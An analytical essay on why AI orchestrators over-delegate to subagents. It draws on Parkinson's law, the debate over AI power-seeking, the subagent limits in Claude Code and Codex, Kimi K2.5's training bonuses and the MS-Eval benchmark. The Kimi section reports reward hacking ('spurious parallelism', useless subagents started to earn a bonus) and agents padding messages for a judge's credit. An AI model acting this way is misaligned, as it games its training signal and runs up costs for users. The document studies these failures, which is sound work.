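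In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and might fail. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to accumulate resources would only delay the milk. Similarly, an orchestrator that has to correct one spelling mistake would take longer to write a brief, wait for a subagent and read its report than to make the correction itself.

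Gallow also tests the idea formally by assuming that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Resources are valuable mostly for later decisions, so he also examines decisions with several stages. Overall, he finds three biases: towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources. Two of the three biases would seem to conflict when an orchestrator decides whether to start subagents. Starting five may give it more choices later, but also leaves more to chance, because it cannot foresee what they will report.

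Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection, using bank robbery as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He is arguing against the claim that AI systems would want enough power to take permanent control from humanity, which he says is very different from wanting some power. But an agent over-delegates if it starts just a few subagents too many. That may hurt only the person who pays, so scruples like Thorstad's would do little to prevent it. Gallow's milk example is the better objection here, because it depends only on cost and delay.

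Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem is roughly that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more outcomes within reach. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one state, or enter a room with two states and stay in either. If three different rewards are assigned to the states at random, the best state will be in the room two times out of three. An orchestrator with ten subagents presumably has more outcomes within reach than an agent working alone, so the theorem might seem to imply that an agent would usually do better by spawning subagents.

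Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room has two, the best reward will be in Dreamland 98 times out of 100. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there. A sophisticated agent would more likely treat the 98 states as nearly the same, which would make counting states a poor way to predict its behaviour. Any particular agent also acts on the rewards it has, not on random rearrangements of them. For an orchestrator that developers have trained on thousands of tasks, a record of how often it delegated is better evidence than a theorem about random goals.

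In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two sides. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, an orchestrator with three subagents running and 40,000 tokens left in its budget is better placed than one with no subagents and 100,000 tokens if the task divides into three parts, but worse placed if each step depends on the one before. An orchestrator repairing a web page has no chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and Tarsney expects the claim to predict more about agents with a good chance of it.

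Both sides argue from definitions, theorems and imagined cases, not from experiments that measured whether a model tends to seek more subagents. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every living person with tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, and it refused. Its reply to a hypothetical question about murder is weak evidence of what it would do if it could spawn subagents freely. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI call for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

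Counting subagents would not be enough to measure an agent's wish for subordinates, because the count also depends on instructions, training rewards and mistakes about the task. An experimenter would have to leave out any instruction to delegate, make each subagent use up part of a budget the agent needs for the task, and include tasks on which extra agents don't help. An agent that kept creating subagents even after seeing that they made no difference would be showing a preference for them beyond their use in the task. The experiment still wouldn't show whether that preference came from an old training reward or from reasoning about what is useful for any goal.

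### Four conditions

Officials multiply in Parkinson's story because subordinates benefit official A, someone else pays them, they stay, and nobody checks whether A needed them. Each of these conditions has a counterpart in AI agents, which an experimenter or a company can change and measure.

| Condition | In A's office | Among agents | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for spawning | C and D help A win promotion | Training or instructions favour subagents whether or not they improve the result | Remove the reward or instruction and count the subagents created on the same tasks |
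| Low price to the spawner | Taxpayers pay C and D | The user pays, and the orchestrator has no budget to protect | Charge the orchestrator for each subagent and count again |
| Persistence | C and D keep their jobs | Subagents outlive the task and can start others | Count the agents still in existence a month later |
| Weak checks on need | Nobody asks whether A is really overworked | Nobody compares the result with what one agent would have produced | Run the task with one agent and compare quality, time and cost |

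The reward raises m, the number of other agents that each agent starts. A low price and weak checks let m stay high even when the extra agents add nothing. These three conditions are enough to cause expensive over-delegation in every task. Persistence raises s, the share of agents that remain, which turns the over-delegation into a growing staff.

A cap on subagents limits their number without checking whether each one is needed. A limit of ten allows ten useless subagents and may stop a task that needed twelve. The rule in *LCM* comes closer to checking need because it depends on what a subagent intends to delegate, and refuses a request to hand over all of the subagent's work. Comparing the run with a single agent's work is a stronger check, but it requires doing the task twice.

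Parkinson's claim about work needs a separate test, because an agent that always starts five subagents might be getting tasks that suit five. An experimenter could ask an orchestrator to review 12 unrelated files, then six, three and one, keeping the instructions, price and limits the same. If it starts fewer subagents when there are fewer files, the number depends on the work. If it starts about as many for one file as for 12, it is behaving like official A.

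## Anthropic's research system and the limits products set on subagents

In 2025, early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Its developers responded mainly by adding rules to the prompt that tied the number of subagents to the difficulty of the question. Makers of coding agents also set hard limits on subagents in their software, and Anthropic loosened and tightened its own limits several times in the summer of 2026.

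### How the research system divides a question

The system answers questions by searching the web and the user's own files. As Anthropic described it in June 2025, a lead agent (the orchestrator) first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once, each with its own part of the question, and waits for them all to finish. As in the semiconductor example, it can start more if their reports leave gaps. At the end, a separate agent goes through the documents and the report to add citations.

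Running subagents in parallel, and letting each make several searches at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the lead agent decides for itself whether it needs more subagents, as Parkinson's official A did with subordinates.

Early agents started too many subagents, kept working when they already had enough results, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with too many updates. The updates are an example of Parkinson's second factor, because the agents were making work for each other. In the version that Anthropic described, subagents could not coordinate with each other, so they could not distract each other this way. Starting too many subagents was the more expensive mistake. Fifty subagents of the size in the semiconductor example would cost at least $32.50 at Claude Fable 5's prices, when one of them might have found the answer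 for 65 cents.

Under Anthropic's new rules, the lead agent matches the number of agents and tool calls to the complexity of the task. Simple fact-finding needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, such as searches. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, or 20 to 60 in total. Complex research might use more than ten subagents, each with a clearly separate responsibility.

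These rules make the number of subagents depend on the work, which Parkinson said did not happen with headcount in offices. However, the lead agent still has to classify the question, and Anthropic wrote the rules because agents are poor judges of how much effort a task needs. A lead agent that mistakes a simple question for complex research now has a written reason to start more than ten subagents. Even the low end of a range can be more than a question needs. Asking which of two phones is cheaper is a direct comparison, so it could get two subagents when one agent would settle it in a couple of searches. Anthropic says the rules help prevent overinvestment in simple queries, but its post gives no counts from before and after the change.

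### Better staff or more spending

Anthropic reports that on its internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

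The post gives the gain but not the two scores. If the gain is relative and the top score is 100, the single agent scored at most 53, because a 90.2% gain would raise 53 to about 100. The evaluation must therefore have contained a lot that one agent could not do. This makes it a fair test of whether subagents help with hard, wide-ranging questions, but it provides little evidence about simple queries, where the early system over-delegated.

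In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. If those averages hold for the evaluation, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it outperformed.

Anthropic also analyzed performance on a different test, BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find information that is hard to locate on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%, and the number of agents was not one of these three factors.

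Suppose a single agent scores 40 with 100,000 tokens, and a team scores 76 with 375,000. If the single agent would also have reached 76 with 375,000 tokens, the team's entire gain came from the extra tokens. If it would have stayed at 40, because its context window was full or it kept following the same wrong lead, the subagents made the extra tokens useful. If it would have reached 60, the extra tokens and the subagents both helped. The 80% figure doesn't show which case is true, because runs with more agents also tend to use more tokens.

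Anthropic reads the finding as support for its design, and writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem." That is a reasonable defence if a single agent could not use those tokens well. But it means subagents are valuable as a way to use more computation, and Anthropic's post mentions another way to improve performance with less. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

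A strong correlation between token use and performance doesn't show that the last subagent was worth adding. Scores could rise steeply between one subagent and five, then hardly at all between five and 50, and token use would still predict performance well overall. To separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of using more tokens, an experimenter would have to give the single agent and the team the same number of tokens.

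### Limits on depth, numbers and permission

In the same post, Anthropic said that most coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel than research tasks did. Less than a year later, in May 2026, it introduced "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code, in which Claude writes a script that runs dozens to hundreds of subagents (Anthropic, 2026). By then, limits on subagents had come to matter most in coding agents.

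The default limits below come from Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's documentation for Codex as of June 2026, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent.

| Default limit | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers of subagents below the main agent | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Subagents running at once | 20 in a session | 6 in a session | 8 for each agent that starts them |

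Limits on the layers of delegation and on the number of subagents running at once don't restrict how many subagents a task creates in total, and Anthropic states that Claude Code has no limit on that total. If 20 subagents are always running and each takes six minutes, a session creates 200 an hour, which would cost $130 at 65 cents each. The cap on simultaneous subagents therefore limits how fast a session can spend money, but not how much it can spend in total.

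A limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each agent or to the whole session. OpenClaw allows each agent five active children. If every agent used its full allowance, five layers would hold 3,905 subagents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), unless another limit stopped them first. Claude Code's cap counts all the subagents in a session together, so adding layers does not raise it.

Claude Code's cap has several exceptions. Anthropic does not enforce it in sessions that use ultracode, a mode listed among Claude's effort settings. Scripted workflows and teams of agents have their own limits. Claude can also resume a finished subagent without checking the cap, which can push the number running above 20. Claude Code keeps the transcripts of finished subagents for 30 days by default, so a resumed subagent still has its full history. Finished subagents use no tokens until Claude resumes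 them, whereas Parkinson's C and D drew their salaries whether or not A had work for them.

Codex was stricter in June 2026 and started subagents only when the user explicitly asked for them. OpenAI also advised users to keep the limit of one layer unless they specifically needed more. It warned that with more layers, a broad instruction to delegate could lead to "repeated fan-out", where subagents follow the same instruction and start subagents of their own. The cap on open threads would still apply, but the run would cost more and be harder to predict.

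Asking users whether they want subagents doesn't establish whether the task needs them. One experimental feature of Codex starts a subagent for every row of a spreadsheet, so a user with 300 rows can create 300 subagents with a single request. That may be sensible if each row describes a separate program to review, but it is over-delegation if each row needs only a one-line answer, even though the user permitted it.

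### Anthropic's changes in the summer of 2026

Claude Code at first did not let subagents start their own subagents. According to the blog claudefa.st, a release on 9 June 2026 allowed chains up to five levels deep. Boris Cherny, who announced the change, said it was meant to manage context better and that five was a starting point. Anthropic (2026) said the cap was meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees". Until Anthropic fixed a bug, however, subagents running in the foreground, where the main agent waits for them, could start nested chains of any length.

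Anthropic soon began discouraging the delegation it had just made easier. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.176* (2026), one of a series of unofficial release summaries, reports that on 13 June new instructions told Claude to handle work with several angles itself. The instructions became stricter on 19 July. *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), from the same series, says they told Claude not to start subagents unless the user asked for them, and not to treat words such as "thorough" as a reason to start several. Claude was to do small jobs itself and not start a subagent just to check work it could handle alone. Once it had delegated a task, it was to stick with that decision and not redo the work.

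The last instruction, against double-checking, would have saved official A from redoing his subordinates' letter. But Anthropic gave up some useful checks to avoid the useless ones, and an independent check is one of the good reasons to start a subagent.

Two days later, Anthropic added limits that did not depend on Claude following instructions. According to the release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*, a cap of 20 prevents one message from starting an unbounded number of background agents. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that subagents could no longer start their own subagents unless the user changed a setting. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) stopped Claude from launching the code-review and deep-research commands on its own.

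The July release also fixed a fault in the spending limit. Users can set a maximum dollar amount for a run, but before the fix, background subagents could keep running at the user's expense after the budget ran out. A working limit protects users from a very large bill, but it won't make the orchestrator more economical if the orchestrator has no information about it.

In August, Anthropic removed Claude Code's cap of 200 subagents per session because long sessions had been unable to start new ones (Anthropic, 2026). A cap on the total applies equally to a week of useful work in one session and to a single message that starts 200 subagents in ten minutes. The cap of 20 at once mainly affects that kind of burst. Anthropic has since turned nesting back on, with a default of three layers instead of five.

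OpenAI also changed its rules on when Codex could start subagents. While subagents were still an experimental feature, the Codex documentation said that Codex would decide automatically when to start one. By June 2026, the user had to ask. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* that a release later that month added an optional "proactive" mode, in which Codex could again start subagents without a request, within the same caps.

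These changes show that both companies had trouble deciding how freely an agent should delegate. They are weaker evidence of how often agents ran out of control. Anthropic's developers observed the 50 subagents, but the caps were meant to prevent "runaway concurrent trees" and "unbounded" background agents, and a company may set a cap before either has occurred.

### Does a cap become a target?

A staff ceiling works if an office stops hiring at the limit and stays below it when there is less to do, but an office can also treat the ceiling as a target and fill every post because the post exists. An agent could do the same with a cap only if it had access to the number and some reason to reach it.

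Claude Code's caps seem to limit how many subagents Claude starts without encouraging it to reach the limit. When 20 subagents are already running, an attempt to start another fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry. Anthropic explains that a subagent in the lowest permitted layer usually doesn't have the tool for starting others, so it does the work itself. An agent that learns about a limit only by reaching it cannot plan to use all of it. The sessions that reached the old cap of 200 were long, which suggests that Claude reached it as work accumulated, not by aiming for it.

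Users can also raise the limit on subagents. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude responds to a limit either by doing the work directly or by asking the user to raise it. Official A did the latter when he asked for C and D. The user can't see what one agent would have produced without the extra help, so he has little basis for refusing. If the user always agrees, the limit adds an approval step without restricting the number of subagents.

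Numbers and instructions that the model reads are more likely to become targets. Guidance to use "more than ten subagents" for complex research suggests how many to start, whereas a cap of 20 only sets a maximum. Users write such guidance too. Anthropic suggests putting "use proactively" in a subagent's description to encourage delegation, and the description of its sample code reviewer includes an instruction to use it immediately after writing or changing code. If Claude followed that instruction literally, it would start a reviewer even after correcting a spelling mistake.

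Changing the cap would show whether it acts as a ceiling or a target. An experimenter could run the same mix of small and large tasks with a limit of 20 subagents and then 40, keeping the prompt the same. If the cap is a ceiling, only the tasks that had reached 20 will use more subagents. If it is a target, a task that used four may start using eight. Claude Code users could try this on their own work by changing one setting.

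## Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator rewarded for starting subagents

During part of the training of its model Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave the orchestrator a bonus for starting subagents, whether or not they improved the answer. Moonshot added the bonus because orchestrators often did all the work themselves, the opposite of official A's fault. It reduced the bonus to zero over the course of training, but the orchestrator could still add useless subagents without raising Moonshot's measure of how long a task took.

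### Training the orchestrator alone

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the orchestrator has two extra tools. One creates a type of subagent with a name and standing instructions, and the other gives a subagent a task. The orchestrator can also search, browse and run code, so it can always choose to work alone. According to the launch post on the Kimi website, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls.

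Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator but not the subagents, which ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. In training, Moonshot treated a subagent's report as information for the orchestrator to use, like a search result.

Moonshot froze the subagents partly because it is hard to judge each member of a team by the team's final score. An orchestrator might get the right answer with five subagents even though one reported a false date, because it ignored that date. Rewarding all five would reinforce whatever led to the false date. Training every agent at once can also be unstable.

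Only the orchestrator has the tools for starting subagents, so there is one layer of subagents below it. Under the same restriction, A in Parkinson's office could have hired C and D, but C and D could not have hired E, F, G and H.

### A bonus for starting subagents and a bonus for finishing

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel is a bonus for starting subagents, and r_finish is a bonus for the share of subtasks they complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count.

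The bonus for starting subagents addresses "serial collapse", a failure the launch post calls common, in which the orchestrator does everything itself although it could delegate. This probably happens because an orchestrator new to delegation writes poor briefs, so it does worse with subagents than alone. Moonshot's training compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones, so the orchestrator delegates less and less, until it has no successful examples of delegation to learn from. The bonus keeps the orchestrator delegating long enough to improve.

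Serial collapse is evidence against the idea that a capable agent will multiply subagents whatever its goal, since Moonshot had to reward its orchestrator for starting them. But Moonshot does not report how often the collapse occurred, and an orchestrator that avoids subagents because it uses them badly might start more once it improves.

The bonus creates a problem Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism," in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. This is a form of reward hacking, or raising a score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage. Suppose success is worth 1 point and each subagent adds a bonus of 0.02. An orchestrator that works alone and succeeds in 70% of its attempts averages 0.70 points. If it starts ten useless subagents whose reports distract it, it may succeed in only 60% of its attempts but average 0.80 points, so training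 would teach it to start them.

Moonshot added the bonus for finished subtasks to prevent this. The bonus discourages hopeless or badly defined subtasks, but it also rewards finishing subtasks that nobody needed. For example, ten subagents that each look up today's date will all succeed. Parkinson's officials also finished their work, even though A didn't need it.

*Kimi K2.5* describes spurious parallelism but does not measure how often orchestrators did this, or compare training with and without the bonus for finished subtasks. Zhang's (2026) survey of 84 papers, benchmarks and systems, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, also describes the failure, but its example is Moonshot's own training, so it adds no independent evidence.

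Zhang also describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over a single agent, whereas Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward", a reward for creating subagents. The difference matters because an orchestrator could not earn a reward for speedup by starting ten useless subagents.

Another failure in the survey is closer to Parkinson's second factor. When a judge scores the messages that agents send each other, the agents may write longer ones to earn more credit, which gives the recipients more to read.

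### What happens when the bonuses end

Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that the finished orchestrator is optimized only for task success. With both at zero, the orchestrator in the example above averages 0.70 points alone and 0.60 with the ten useless subagents, so training favours working alone.

Ending the bonuses has less effect on useless subagents that do no harm, because a score for the result alone doesn't penalise them. That score therefore doesn't discourage a habit the orchestrator learned under the bonuses. Training also can't correct the habit if the orchestrator starts subagents in every attempt, because there are no attempts without them for comparison. Always starting subagents is the reverse of serial collapse, and Moonshot's reward has no bonus for working alone.

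Zhang also notes that when an orchestrator starts a subagent and succeeds, the run does not show whether the subagent deserves credit, because the orchestrator might have succeeded without it. Zhang concludes in the survey that no reward based on actual runs can settle the question. That seems too strong for training that samples several attempts at each task, because attempts with subagents can be compared with attempts without them, unless all the attempts make the same choice.

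If the bonuses end too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone, and if they end late, it has little training time left to unlearn wasteful habits. Moonshot has not published the schedule for reducing the bonuses.

During training, accuracy and the average amount of parallel work rose together. Subagent use increased as the bonus shrank, which may mean the subagents were useful. But without the schedule for reducing the bonus, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the increase came after the bonus ended.

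Moonshot also wrote training tasks that favoured delegation, though the prompts did not tell the orchestrator to use subagents. A single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within its step limit. They included searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. Such tasks can teach an orchestrator how to delegate, but they give it little practice at recognising a question that one agent could answer.

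### Critical steps and free subagents

Moonshot limits a run by its "critical steps", a version of the critical path. It divides the run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents that work in parallel. The length of the stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the subagent that takes longest:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

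Suppose an orchestrator starts three subagents in parallel, which take 10, 8 and 7 steps. Leaving aside the orchestrator's own step, there are 10 critical steps and 25 steps in total. One agent doing the same work in sequence would need 25 critical steps, 2.5 times as many. Now suppose the orchestrator also starts five more subagents, which take 10 steps each and find nothing new. The number of critical steps is still 10, but the total rises to 75, so the user pays for three times as many steps.

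The measure does discourage some kinds of over-delegation. If one of the extra subagents takes 14 steps, the path grows to 14. Starting a subagent for a job that the orchestrator could do in one step also lengthens the path, because the orchestrator uses a step to start it and then waits. But a useless subagent doesn't lengthen the path if it finishes before the slowest useful one. Moonshot correctly argues that such subagents bring "little benefit", but the orchestrator also has little reason to avoid them.

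The step limits in Moonshot's tests made subagents even more attractive. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, while each subagent could take up to 100 of its own. Starting one subagent therefore raised the limit on total steps from 15 to 115.

Useless subagents can also make a system look faster than it is. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure speedup as the total number of steps divided by the critical steps, and warn that redundant subagents inflate it. In the example, the five useless subagents raise the speedup from 2.5 to 7.5, but the answer arrives no sooner.

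### Gains in accuracy and speed

Moonshot compared Agent Swarm with a single Kimi K2.5 agent on three tests. In WideSearch, agents collect many pieces of information, and their score reflects both how many of the required items they find and how many of the items they return are correct. Moonshot's own test includes tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

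| Test | One agent | One agent that clears its context | Agent Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, Moonshot emphasises the swarm's 17.8-point gain over a single agent that scored 60.6. That agent automatically failed any question that exceeded its context window. When Moonshot let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, gaining 14.3 of the 17.8 points without any subagents. The swarm's remaining 3.5-point lead comes from a single run of the test, though the swarm also needed substantially fewer critical steps. The gains on the other two tests might also shrink if the single agent could clear its context.

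The evidence for speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score. When the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, from 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the swarm's rose from 0.6 to 1.6 times that baseline. It is not entirely clear whether Moonshot measured time or steps. The technical report presents these figures as execution time, but the launch post gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which it says translates into up to 4.5 times less waiting.

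Moonshot published no comparison of the total tokens or money that the swarm and the single agent used, and neither total can be calculated from the speedup alone. If a single agent needs 90 steps and the swarm's longest chain of steps is 20, the swarm is 4.5 times faster. That is true whether its subagents divided the 90 steps without overlap or 20 subagents took 20 steps each, for a total of 400.

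### Nine subagents for nine video clips

One example in *Kimi K2.5* includes both sensible delegation and what looks like over-delegation. A user asked for a web page about a complete playthrough of a video game, recorded in 32 videos totalling 24 hours. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per video. That was reasonable because the videos were long and each subagent could work independently. The orchestrator was also following a file of instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos.

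The orchestrator then started nine more subagents to cut short clips from the videos. It gave one of them the complete command for cutting a ten-second clip, and the subagent ran the command and reported that it had worked. The orchestrator could run commands itself, so it could have cut all the clips with one short script instead of writing nine briefs and reading nine reports.

Moonshot chose this example to demonstrate the product, so it is not evidence of how often the orchestrator over-delegates. Measuring that requires tasks that one agent can do just as well alone. The benchmark MS-Eval uses such tasks to test a later model, Kimi K3.

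### Training without a bonus for subagents

Wu and colleagues trained research swarms without any bonus for delegation. They rewarded only a correct final answer and did not penalize the use of tokens or steps. Unlike Moonshot, they trained the subagents together with the orchestrator. A separate model labelled each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A subagent whose report was harmful got no credit when the team succeeded, and one whose report was helpful got no blame when the team failed. This addresses the false-date problem without freezing the subagents.

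Before this training, subagents did not help the model Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp, where it scored 59.0% without them and 58.0% with them. After training, it scored 66.5% without them and 73.5% with them. The model had learned to get more out of delegation with little change in its average token use per question with subagents, which went from about 331,000 to 337,000.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came before reinforcement learning. The model already scored 72.5% with subagents after supervised training, in which it learned from examples. Reinforcement learning added only one percentage point, but it shortened the average critical path from 403 steps to 244.

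In the same study, the orchestrator was trained alone, with frozen subagents. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.4%, and the critical path grew from 403 steps to 422. The orchestrator got no bonus for starting subagents, so this did not test Moonshot's method, but it does provide some evidence about serial collapse. An orchestrator that always works alone has a speedup of exactly 1, and this one's rose from 1.35 to 1.42, so it had not stopped using subagents. It may have kept using them because it could already delegate when reinforcement learning began. If so, good examples may prevent serial collapse without a bonus for starting subagents.

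In the longest run, which trained the orchestrator and subagents together, the critical path began to grow faster after about 50 rounds of training, without a lasting increase in correct answers. Wu and colleagues do not report the number of subagents per question, so the extra steps may have come from longer searches rather than more subagents. They recommend considering cost as well as accuracy when choosing which version of a model to keep.

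### Charging the orchestrator

The most direct way to discourage useless subagents is to subtract the resources they use from the reward. *AOrchestra* defines the orchestrator's objective as success minus λ times cost, where cost may include tokens, tool calls, time or money. Unlike the weights in Moonshot's reward, λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Suppose success is worth 1 point and each step by any agent subtracts 0.002. The three subagents that took 25 steps in total would reduce the reward by 0.05 points, and all eight would reduce it by 0.15. The five extra subagents would have to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points to be worth starting.

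*AOrchestra* first trained a small model to imitate 2,000 runs by a stronger one, instead of using reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator on this objective. The small model's accuracy on the GAIA benchmark rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, but it made 56% more attempts at subtasks, and the average cost of a task rose from 36 cents to 68. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $2.78. That may be a good price for a difficult research question, but the model did not learn to judge whether an answer was worth the extra cost.

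In a second experiment, another model repeatedly revised the orchestrator's instructions after seeing both its scores and its costs. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, and the average cost fell from 70 cents to 57. The gain in accuracy amounts to five of the 165 tasks, so it may be luck. The saving is larger, but the orchestrator also chose which model each subagent used, so the saving may have come from cheaper models rather than fewer subagents. The orchestrator in this system cannot do any of the work itself, so even the simplest task needs at least one subagent.

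Moonshot could adapt one of its existing training methods, Toggle, to penalize the use of subagents. Toggle alternates between training periods with and without a token limit. During the limited periods, a correct answer gets no reward if it is too long, but the limit applies only to problems that the model already solves reliably. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle shortened answers by 25% to 30% with little loss of accuracy. Moonshot does not say whether the limit ever included subagents' tokens. If it did, an orchestrator could first learn to delegate and then learn to stop using unnecessary subagents.

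An orchestrator must also learn when to stop delegating and give its answer. In the survey, which covers work up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained this decision. The surveyed systems ended a run when it reached a fixed limit or when an outside check accepted the answer. Zhang suggests rewarding the decision to stop with a score that subtracts a penalty for continuing.

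## MS-Eval: how often models delegate when they need not

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 166 office tasks. The researchers thought one agent could do 77 of these well enough alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents for 72 of those 77 tasks, while the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 did so for only seven. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, delegation also depended on the kind of subagent available. It started subagents for seven of the 77 tasks when it could choose from general-purpose ones and for 44 when it could choose from specialists.

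### Solo tasks and team tasks

The tasks simulate office work such as managing university courses, analysing sales data and surveying research papers. For each task, Ding and colleagues wrote a plan for when to start subagents, of what type, and for which part of the work. They aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep long searches out of the main agent's context window. They planned no subagents for 77 tasks, called solo tasks, and often many for the other 89, called team tasks. In one team task, a doctoral student wants a spreadsheet and a slide presentation about five recent papers on language models. The plan has nine subagents. Two look through a guide to writing surveys and a database of papers, five then read one paper each, and the last two make the spreadsheet and the slides.

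The benchmark has two error rates:

over-delegation rate = solo tasks in which the model starts a subagent / 77

under-delegation rate = team tasks in which the model starts no subagent / 89

A subagent that only makes plans does not count. In the main comparison, every model could choose from the same specialist subagents.

| Model | Over-delegation rate | Under-delegation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
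| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol started subagents in 92% of team tasks and 93.5% of solo tasks, so its decisions to delegate had almost as little to do with the work as Parkinson claimed staff numbers did. The other seven models all delegated more often on team tasks than on solo tasks, with differences ranging from 11 percentage points (MiniMax-M3) to 33 (Kimi K3).

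These rates don't distinguish a model that starts one subagent from one that starts 20, but another pair of scores gives a rough idea of how much each model delegates. Ding and colleagues matched the pieces of work each model delegated with the pieces in their own plans. GPT-5.6 Sol covered 66.7% of the planned pieces, but only 29.6% of what it delegated matched the plans. If the plans contained 300 pieces, it would have covered 200 and delegated about 676, or 2.25 times as many as planned. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 delegated about half as many pieces as planned.

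GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 mostly erred by delegating too often, with 72 and 50 unneeded delegations against seven and eight missed ones. A reward or instruction that favours subagents would explain this pattern better than simple misjudgement would. Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3 more often erred by delegating too little. All eight models had the same prompt, so their training probably explains much of the difference. Moonshot rewarded an earlier Kimi model for starting subagents, yet Kimi K3 started them too rarely by the researchers' standard. Either the effect of such a reward does not always last, or Moonshot trained Kimi K3 differently.

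### One model, three set-ups

The comparison within one model says more about causes. Ding and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same tasks with three different set-ups:

| Set-up | Over-delegation rate | Under-delegation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General subagents | 9.0% | 52.8% |
| Named specialists | 57.1% | 16.8% |
| Planner first | 61.0% | 15.7% |

In the first set-up, the orchestrator can start an Explorer (which can only read), a Coder (which can also write), or a Planner. The second replaces the Explorer and the Coder with six specialists, including a Financial-Market-Analyst and an Office-Report-Builder. The third keeps the general subagents but requires the orchestrator to consult the Planner first.

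The model, tasks and token price stayed the same, so a fixed tendency of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to delegate cannot explain both 9% and 57%. But the experiment does not show that job titles alone make a model delegate. The prompt in the specialist set-up also told the orchestrator to give matching work to the "narrowest matching profile", and the six specialists covered most kinds of office work. In one of the prompt's examples, the orchestrator started a specialist to add a single calendar appointment and send an email about it, which an agent could do itself in two steps. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the titles and removing the instruction and examples.

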